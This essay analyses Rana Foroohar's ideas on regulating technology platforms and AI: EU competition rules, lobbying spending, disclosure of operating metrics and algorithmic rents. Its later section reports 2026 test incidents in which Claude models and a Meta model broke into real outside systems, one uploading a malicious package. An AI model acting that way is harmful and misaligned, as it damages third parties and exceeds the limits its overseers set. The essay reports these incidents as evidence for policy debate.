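In 2018 Foroohar told the Carnegie Council that she would love to see a stand-alone regulator for the digital economy, or at least a committee to study what the rules should be. She wanted to avoid a repeat of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis. She said that seven agencies were involved, companies pressed for one loophole after another, and the law ended up like "Swiss cheese".

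By 2019 Foroohar wanted independent experts to spend 12 to 18 months together and "put a pause on the way our digital economy gets shaped". She told Fitch they would look at jobs, productivity, tax, trade, national security and the value of data. She stressed independence because so many supposed experts were paid consultants to the industry. She also suggested "some kind of FDA for technology", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. She argued that digital activity is addictive and said American teenagers spend about seven hours a day on screens.

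A study group is very different from an agency like the FDA. The FDA makes a company show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, usually through trials with a fixed dose and a defined outcome. A social network changes all the time, and its effect on one teenager depends on whether her friends use it. The figure of seven hours a day measures use, and some of those hours are spent on homework or talking to friends.

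The idea would work better for individual features. Platforms already test changes on random groups of users, so a regulator could require them to switch off autoplay or late-night notifications for half of a group of teenagers and compare how the two halves sleep. It could then ban a feature that caused clear harm without judging a whole social network.

The pause is harder to defend. Foroohar didn't say what would stop during those 12 to 18 months. If companies could keep changing their products, the experts' report would be out of date by the time it was finished. Banning changes would freeze a large part of the economy before the government knew which parts were harmful.

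Like Foroohar, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want one body to oversee both data and market power. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they call on Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. "Regulatory debt" is their term for what builds up when a government handles new technology with laws written for other industries and purposes. Their agency would have legal powers from the start and a narrower job than the body Foroohar proposes, leaving out tax and trade. That makes theirs the more practical proposal, although a short study of the addiction question would still be useful.

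Ramzanali and Lenhart also share Foroohar's distrust of self-regulation. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's own regulator for stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law backs it. A single agency does give lobbyists a single target, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, which suggests that he did not expect to control it.

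### Three models of regulation

In a 2018 interview with the Carnegie Council, Foroohar described three approaches to technology. The United States was "extremely laissez-faire". China had a state-run system with "total unlimited data collection", including cities that monitored people around the clock. Europe was looking for a middle way that protected privacy without falling behind. A year later, she expected the three to diverge further on digital trade and data protection.

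When an interviewer asked whether the United States should consider the EU's approach to privacy, including the right to be forgotten, Foroohar said "I think so". She expected companies to move towards asking permission before collecting data, and wanted them to disclose what that data was worth.

Foroohar misdescribed the right to be forgotten. She said it let Europeans have their "entire data trail", including cookies, permanently erased, and that 2 million people had already opted in. The right began with a 2014 court ruling that people could ask search engines to remove certain results for their name, though the pages stay online. The GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, added a broader right to ask a company to erase personal data, for example when the company no longer needs it, with exceptions for free expression and legal duties, among others. Neither right stops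 tracking from starting again the next day. Her 2 million was probably the number of web addresses people had asked Google to delist, and one person could list dozens.

Her description of China is also dated. A 2021 law restricted what Chinese companies may do with personal information but left the state with wide powers, so "unlimited" now describes the government better than the companies.

### Europe's rules on market power

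The GDPR governs what companies do with data but does not limit their size, so the Digital Markets Act is more relevant to Foroohar's main concern. This 2022 EU law sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, which have had to comply since March 2024. CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* explains that the EU wanted to set rules in advance because competition cases were slow and at times ineffective. According to the think tank CEPA, the act requires Google to stop favouring its own products in search results and Apple to open its iPhone software to rivals. The act restricts the behaviour Foroohar complained about at Amazon, but it lets Google and Apple keep all their businesses.

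In February 2024, just before those duties began, she ranked the United States ahead of Europe in a column about a competition conference in Brussels, republished by The Irish Times (2024). She wrote that American officials there talked about power, while Europeans were stuck in the "narrow, technocratic world of pricing models". The EU's top competition official, Olivier Guersent, had called antitrust "a side dish". She also spoke at the conference, on a panel with Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute (The Capitol Forum, *The Great Reordering*, 2024).

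Guersent replied in a letter to the Financial Times. According to The Capitol Forum's *The "Anti-Davos" Sparks Debate Over Direction of EC Antitrust Enforcement* (2024), he cited 25 years of enforcement and the Commission's part in derailing mergers such as Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm. He said the Commission looked at harm to the competitive process rather than consumer welfare. The campaigner Matt Stoller answered that Europe had needed the Digital Markets Act because that enforcement had accomplished so little.

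Foroohar's column never mentions the act, a serious omission. In *Antitrust Undone*, a report for ITIF, Barnett (2026) objects that the act uses categorical bans where American law requires proof of harm to competition. Foroohar had criticized Europe for keeping that approach in its older competition law, while Barnett criticizes it for abandoning the approach in the new rules. She also praised America mostly for what its officials were trying to do, and judges have since refused to order the break-ups those officials sought in both Google cases.

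### Do the European rules work?

Barnett argues that European-style rules would damage American competitiveness and innovation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who might be expected to defend such rules, told Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) that Europeans get new features later because of the EU's strict technology laws. Companies say the required changes make their products worse and threaten privacy. They also have an interest in delay, since customers may blame the EU for it. These delays are a real loss to users, but they are weak evidence that the industry as a whole innovates less.

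Other critics think the rules have changed too little. The American Prospect (2024) granted that the EU could pass laws when Congress hardly could, but added that the Commission seemed to treat regulation and enforcement as separate processes. The Capitol Forum reported that Cristina Caffarra, the economist who organised the Brussels conference, complained of a comfortable group in the field that wanted to continue with "the same playbook". Sebastiano Toffaletti, who represents small European technology firms, wrote that there had been "no change on the ground". All three criticisms came too early to judge the Digital Markets Act.

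The fines since then lend them some support. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act, which a comment piece in The Guardian, *The EU fined Apple and Meta* (2025), called "a slap on the wrist". The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. For Apple that would have been about $39 billion, so its fine was less than 2 percent of the maximum. In July 2026 Google received an €890 million fine, about what it takes in from advertising in a day. McCarthy (2026) treats that fine as an attack on the United States in *Europe's Billion-Dollar Google Fine Is a Shot at American Sovereignty*.

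Fines of this size are unlikely to change a profitable practice, although an order to change it might. They can also take years to collect. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, says Ireland's privacy regulator has yet to collect over €2.8 billion in GDPR fines from Meta, which is fighting them in court.

The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can both delay products and leave market shares unchanged. An essay in ProMarket suggests a further difficulty for Foroohar, quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who warn that Europe risks "irremediable decline" if regulation keeps prevailing over investment. Opening Google's or Apple's systems helps most when competitors are ready to use them, but conduct rules don't finance those competitors.

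### Trade pressure and the AI rules

In the 2024 column Foroohar hoped that America and Europe would jointly restrain Silicon Valley and the Chinese surveillance state. She defended the decision by the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, to withdraw American support for largely unrestricted flows of data across borders. A year later President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign laws that "limit cross-border data flows", as Fortune (2025) reported, and threatened tariffs over foreign technology taxes, fines and rules.

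The pressure continued after the two sides reached a trade deal in 2025. One EU official said the deal had bought "some breathing space", according to The Irish Times' *EU stands its ground on digital rules despite Trump warning* (2025). That November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital rules, the Atlantic Council notes. Part of the dispute predates Trump. A writer for the privacy association IAPP explains that European law tries to prevent harm, while American law usually responds after it occurs, so American companies experience European fines as a kind of tariff. The Google fine shows that Brussels kept enforcing the Digital Markets Act, but it is impossible to tell from the size of the fines whether fear of tariffs kept them small.

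Europe has been more willing to relax its rules on AI. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, including the social scoring that alarmed Foroohar in China, and puts stricter duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. *Ireland can't credibly regulate AI while also living off Big Tech's taxes* (2025), an Irish Times opinion piece from that month, pointed out that enforcement would again fall to national regulators, which is a reasonable worry after the GDPR. Even with perfect enforcement, the act would do little about Foroohar's main complaint, because it regulates what AI systems do and doesn't limit the size of the companies that own them.

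"Laissez-faire" no longer describes the United States very well. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Congress has still not regulated the data, cloud and search markets that AI depends on. But the executive branch now intervenes directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call the federal approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a law passed by Congress.

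## Lobbying, disclosure and the rules for AI

Foroohar thinks technology law is weak largely because technology companies help to write it. A source in her book interviewed for a lobbying job at Google in the early 2000s. Foroohar told Fitch that the company already wanted free data, light regulation and a patent system that favoured its own business over individual inventors. She concludes that executives are lying when they tell Congress they could never have imagined their companies' present position. The story doesn't prove that they are lying, since a company can lobby for friendly laws without knowing how big it will get.

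### How much the companies spend

In 2018 Foroohar called technology the largest lobbying bloc in Washington, and she agreed when her Carnegie Council interviewer ranked it above the drug industry. Lobbying disclosures for 2017 contradict this. Drug and health-product companies reported spending roughly $280 million on federal lobbying, compared with about $50 million for Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google combined. Adding chip and hardware makers would narrow the gap. Her claim is closer to the truth for Google alone, which spent about $18 million, more than any other single company.

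These sums are tiny for the companies. The five took in about $570 billion in 2017, so they spent less than one cent on lobbying for every $100 of revenue.

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation of AI, about twice what the five companies reported for lobbying in 2017. The Wall Street Journal described the wider trend late that year in *Tech Titans Amass Multimillion-Dollar War Chests to Fight AI Regulation*. Legislators risk little by ignoring a lobbyist, but those who anger a large fund may face months of hostile advertisements.

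AI companies disagree about regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Foroohar's account does not easily explain why a company would fund efforts to regulate its own industry more strictly, unless it would secretly benefit from the rules.

### Trade deals, net neutrality and paid experts

Foroohar complained that lobbyists kept pushing Section 230, the liability shield for online services, into trade deals such as "the new NAFTA", the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Such a clause makes the domestic law harder to change. Congress can still narrow the shield, but Mexico or Canada could then object, and American opponents could argue that the change would break an international promise. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, tried to remove the clause in 2019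 and failed. The example supports Foroohar well because few voters follow the text of trade agreements.

Her other main example is net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all internet traffic alike and may not charge websites for faster delivery. She agrees with the principle, but she told Fitch that Silicon Valley had used it in a fight over revenue with the telecoms companies, which had paid to lay the cables. In her account, Google and Netflix send heavy traffic over those cables without paying extra and earn high double-digit profit margins, while the telecoms companies earn low single-digit ones. She preferred the Chinese arrangement, in which companies such as Alibaba have to help pay for rural broadband.

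Several of these details are wrong. Netflix agreed in 2014 to pay Comcast, Verizon and AT&T for direct connections to their networks. In 2018 Verizon and AT&T each kept more than 10 percent of their revenue as profit, a higher share than Netflix. Google could also afford a toll far more easily than a start-up, so net neutrality protects the small firms that Foroohar wants to help. Telecoms companies lobby heavily too, and the technology companies lost the fight over net neutrality. The Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal court struck them down in January 2025.

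Foroohar criticizes academics and experts who take the industry's money, and a well-known dispute over such funding involves the Open Markets Institute, on whose board she now sits. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank with funding from Google, parted with the team that became the institute, two months after the team had praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision. An expert's funding is a good reason to check the work but does not make it wrong, and work from institutes that campaign against Google deserves equal care.

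### The argument about China

In 2019, Foroohar found it "most egregious" that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt were telling Washington that America could not beat China unless their companies grew even bigger. She answered that innovation in Silicon Valley has always come from small firms, and that companies "basically stop innovating" once they go public. She said China is good at directing an economy from the top, so America should rely on its own strength and let many small firms compete. She also doubted the executives' patriotism because their companies wanted more access to the Chinese market, where Raytheon, an American weapons maker, could not do business in the same way.

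The rise of AI supports half of this reply. OpenAI and Anthropic were small firms that overtook much larger ones, but both build on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, thirteen years after Google went public. Both firms also needed billions of dollars and enormous computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. China has also been less top-down than Foroohar expected. DeepSeek, whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund.

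Foroohar's later column in The Irish Times, *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called* (October 2025), explains why small firms now need rich partners. She recalled that in the 1990s anyone could put up a home page for almost nothing. By contrast, the top investors in AI data centres and computing would spend $342 billion in the United States in 2025 alone. American telecoms companies spent $444 billion from 1996 to 2001, or about $74 billion a year, so annual AI spending was more than four times as high, before adjusting for inflation.

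This weakens her case for small firms, but it doesn't make the executives' argument sound. A country may need a few very large suppliers of computing power, but those suppliers don't have to own the AI labs. They could sell to many competing labs on equal terms, much as Foroohar wanted the railroads to carry everyone's coal.

### Measure first, then regulate

Foroohar applied her account to AI in a November 2023 Financial Times column, which Today in the Markets reposted. Britain had just hosted an AI safety summit, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. She thought both paid too much attention to future disasters and too little to stopping AI from eating "everyone's economic lunch".

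Foroohar starts with the rents that a few platforms already earn from data and attention, which antitrust cases have yet to curb in search, advertising or social media. She expected AI to extend the problem because it also depends on users' attention and many of its developers are large platforms. She argued that regulators cannot act on what they do not understand. Company accounts report revenue and profit but omit most operating metrics, the figures a company uses to run its service, such as time spent, clicks and the share of traffic it sends to other sites. She therefore wanted governments to make companies publish these figures before the AI industry "has already gained too much power".

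Foroohar wanted the Commerce Department to use President Biden's executive order on AI to press for standard measures of "both progress and harm", a hope she expressed in a newsletter that the Open Markets Institute republished. The order gave the department little leverage, because it mainly required developers of powerful models to report on safety testing. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

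Companies object that such metrics are trade secrets and that disclosing them would help outsiders game their systems. Foroohar replied that the platforms have already hurt customers and other businesses, as the antitrust cases aim to show. That justifies some disclosure but does not address the worry about gaming, which is a greater risk for some metrics than others. A spammer could exploit Google's exact ranking formula but could do nothing with a figure showing that, say, 40 percent of the top results were advertisements.

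### A metric that would show rent

The column is based on *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, a paper by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato. They argue that attention is scarce and that a platform's algorithms control where it goes. A young platform ranks results by usefulness because it needs users. According to Cambridge Core's *Algorithmic Rents* (2024), platforms become better able to extract rents as they grow. They can give the best positions to whoever pays, and most users will still click near the top.

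Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, applied the theory to Amazon's $37.7 billion advertising business. They argue that shoppers often stay when sponsored products push better ones down the page, because they rely on the ranking itself to judge what is good, and that merchants then have to pay to be visible. Standard competition theory predicts that the shoppers will leave.

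A simple formula shows why ordinary accounts can hide this:

advertising revenue = searches × paid places per search × revenue per paid place

Suppose a shopping site shows ten results at the top of each search. Two are paid, and each brings in 10 cents per search, so a million searches earn $200,000. A year later the site earns $500,000. Searches may have grown to 2.5 million with still two paid results, or they may have stayed at one million while the site increased the paid results to five. The revenue is the same either way, but the paid share of the top results is 20 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

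In the second case, the sellers of three products that ranked near the top on merit must now pay to keep their positions. If one of those products costs $20 and an equally good sponsored product costs $23, a shopper who trusts the ranking also loses $3. A high paid share does not by itself prove rent, because a new seller may advertise to introduce something better. Regulators would have to compare the sponsored products with the ones they displaced on price and quality.

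Anyone can count sponsored results by running searches, so this metric hardly needs a new law. Compulsory disclosure would add much more if it covered what outsiders cannot see, which is how many people search, what they click and how sales change when the company alters its ranking.

Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff (2026), in *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation*, applied a model to data on Amazon product search and Google's ranking of text passages. For buyers who cannot leave, they estimated a loss of 63 percent on Amazon and 44 percent on Google, relative to what a planner acting for society would achieve. The losses shrink when buyers can use the platform less, so the result depends heavily on how locked in people are. Better data from the companies could help to establish that.

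Chatbots carried little advertising when Foroohar wrote, so she was partly forecasting. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A chatbot may recommend one product where a search page lists ten, which leaves the user with less to compare. A useful metric would be how often a company earns money from the product its chatbot recommends.

Radsch's *AI Will Supercharge Surveillance Capitalism*, written for the Open Markets Institute, makes a later version of Foroohar's argument. It opens with Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Figures on how many hours children spend with chatbots, and how often at night, could help regulators spot such dangers. These figures are also operating metrics, so Foroohar's proposal could reveal some harms unrelated to prices.

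### Her columns since 2024

In her later columns, Foroohar writes about AI mainly as an investment story. In *Beware AI euphoria*, published in the Financial Times in March 2024, she cited an estimate that it would take 4,500 years of dividends from Nvidia, which makes AI chips, to equal its share price. A senior employee at a leading AI company told her that the profit forecasts rested "more on speculation than substance". She doubted that developers would keep getting copyrighted material, energy and water so cheaply, and noted efforts in America and Europe to make them disclose their energy and water use. Such requirements would extend her case for disclosure, which had concerned attention, to physical resources.

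She also saw workers as a source of rules for AI. She wrote that the Hollywood writers' strike was at its core about control of AI. Under the 2023 agreement that ended the strike, studios cannot force writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was generated by it. The writers got a disclosure rule without waiting for Congress, though few American workers have a union strong enough to do the same.

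In the October 2025 column, Foroohar worried about a crash. Unprofitable companies in an index of smaller American firms had outperformed profitable ones since April, as had happened during the dotcom boom, and more Americans held more stock than ever. She wrote that the largest AI investors were "not about to go broke", partly because they relied less on debt than the telecoms companies had. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds within days, which weakened her point about debt.

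Neither column discusses the danger that AI systems might cause serious harm by acting against their developers' wishes. QOSHE lists eight of her columns from the Australian Financial Review between October 2024 and October 2025, and only the one on the boom is about AI. The others cover subjects such as tariffs, cryptocurrency and rare earths. This work shows no sign that her view of safety risk had changed since 2023, but all of it predates the incidents of 2026. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a business article in The Irish Times from September 2026, calls slowing the pace of innovation "the right decision", though a hard one practically and politically.

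### Safety risks in the present

In her 2023 column, Foroohar wrote that there was "an argument to be made" for focusing a bit less on "Terminator-style" scenarios and much more on economic disclosure. That position was easier to defend when most of those scenarios were hypothetical.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in *An AI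 model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing.

Data on clicks, time spent or paid results would not have revealed any of this. A duty to report safety tests and incidents might have, and Biden's order contained an early version of that duty. Foroohar called the order "a good start", so she did not reject safety reporting. But her ranking of the two problems looks wrong now. She wanted regulators to deal with present harms, and by that standard, break-ins at real companies deserve at least as much attention as hidden advertising data.

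Her side can reasonably reply that a few companies also control the evidence on safety. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also said that an August risk report from Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

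As with Amazon's rankings, the company decides what the public may know. But Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than platforms usually do, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. Foroohar asked for a public disclosure scheme, but for this kind of evidence it would be safer to give a government agency full access and publish its conclusions, with the agency rather than the company deciding what to redact.

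### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once favoured a sequence close to Foroohar's. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer objects that this is too timid for someone who warns of a catastrophe for civilisation. The criticism applies less to Foroohar, who was mostly worried about slower economic harms. But starting with disclosure is a poor plan for any risk that could grow faster than Congress can act.

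By November 2026 Amodei wanted much more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading labs and a government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In August Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

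Foroohar's writing from 2018 to 2023 suggests that she would share some of Sacks's suspicion but still support much of the plan. She wanted independent experts and thought the industry could not regulate itself, which fits outside testing and a government veto. She would object if the labs chose or paid their own evaluators. After her experience with the Dodd-Frank banking reform, she would have reason to fear that lobbyists would fill a long law with exceptions.

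A company's request for a law amounts to capture only if the law favours that company. The waiting period would slow Anthropic itself, and the government could block its training runs. Sacks's charge would be more convincing if the rules also covered small developers, which could not afford the same tests. But Amodei aims his plan at frontier labs, so it would not apply to most start-ups. A challenger would face the full cost only once it became a serious rival, and public funding for the tests could reduce that cost.

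From Foroohar's point of view, the plan's larger gap is that it regulates how companies train models but not their market power. A lab could pass every safety test and still have an exclusive deal with the owner of the data centres, or take hidden payments for what its chatbot recommends.
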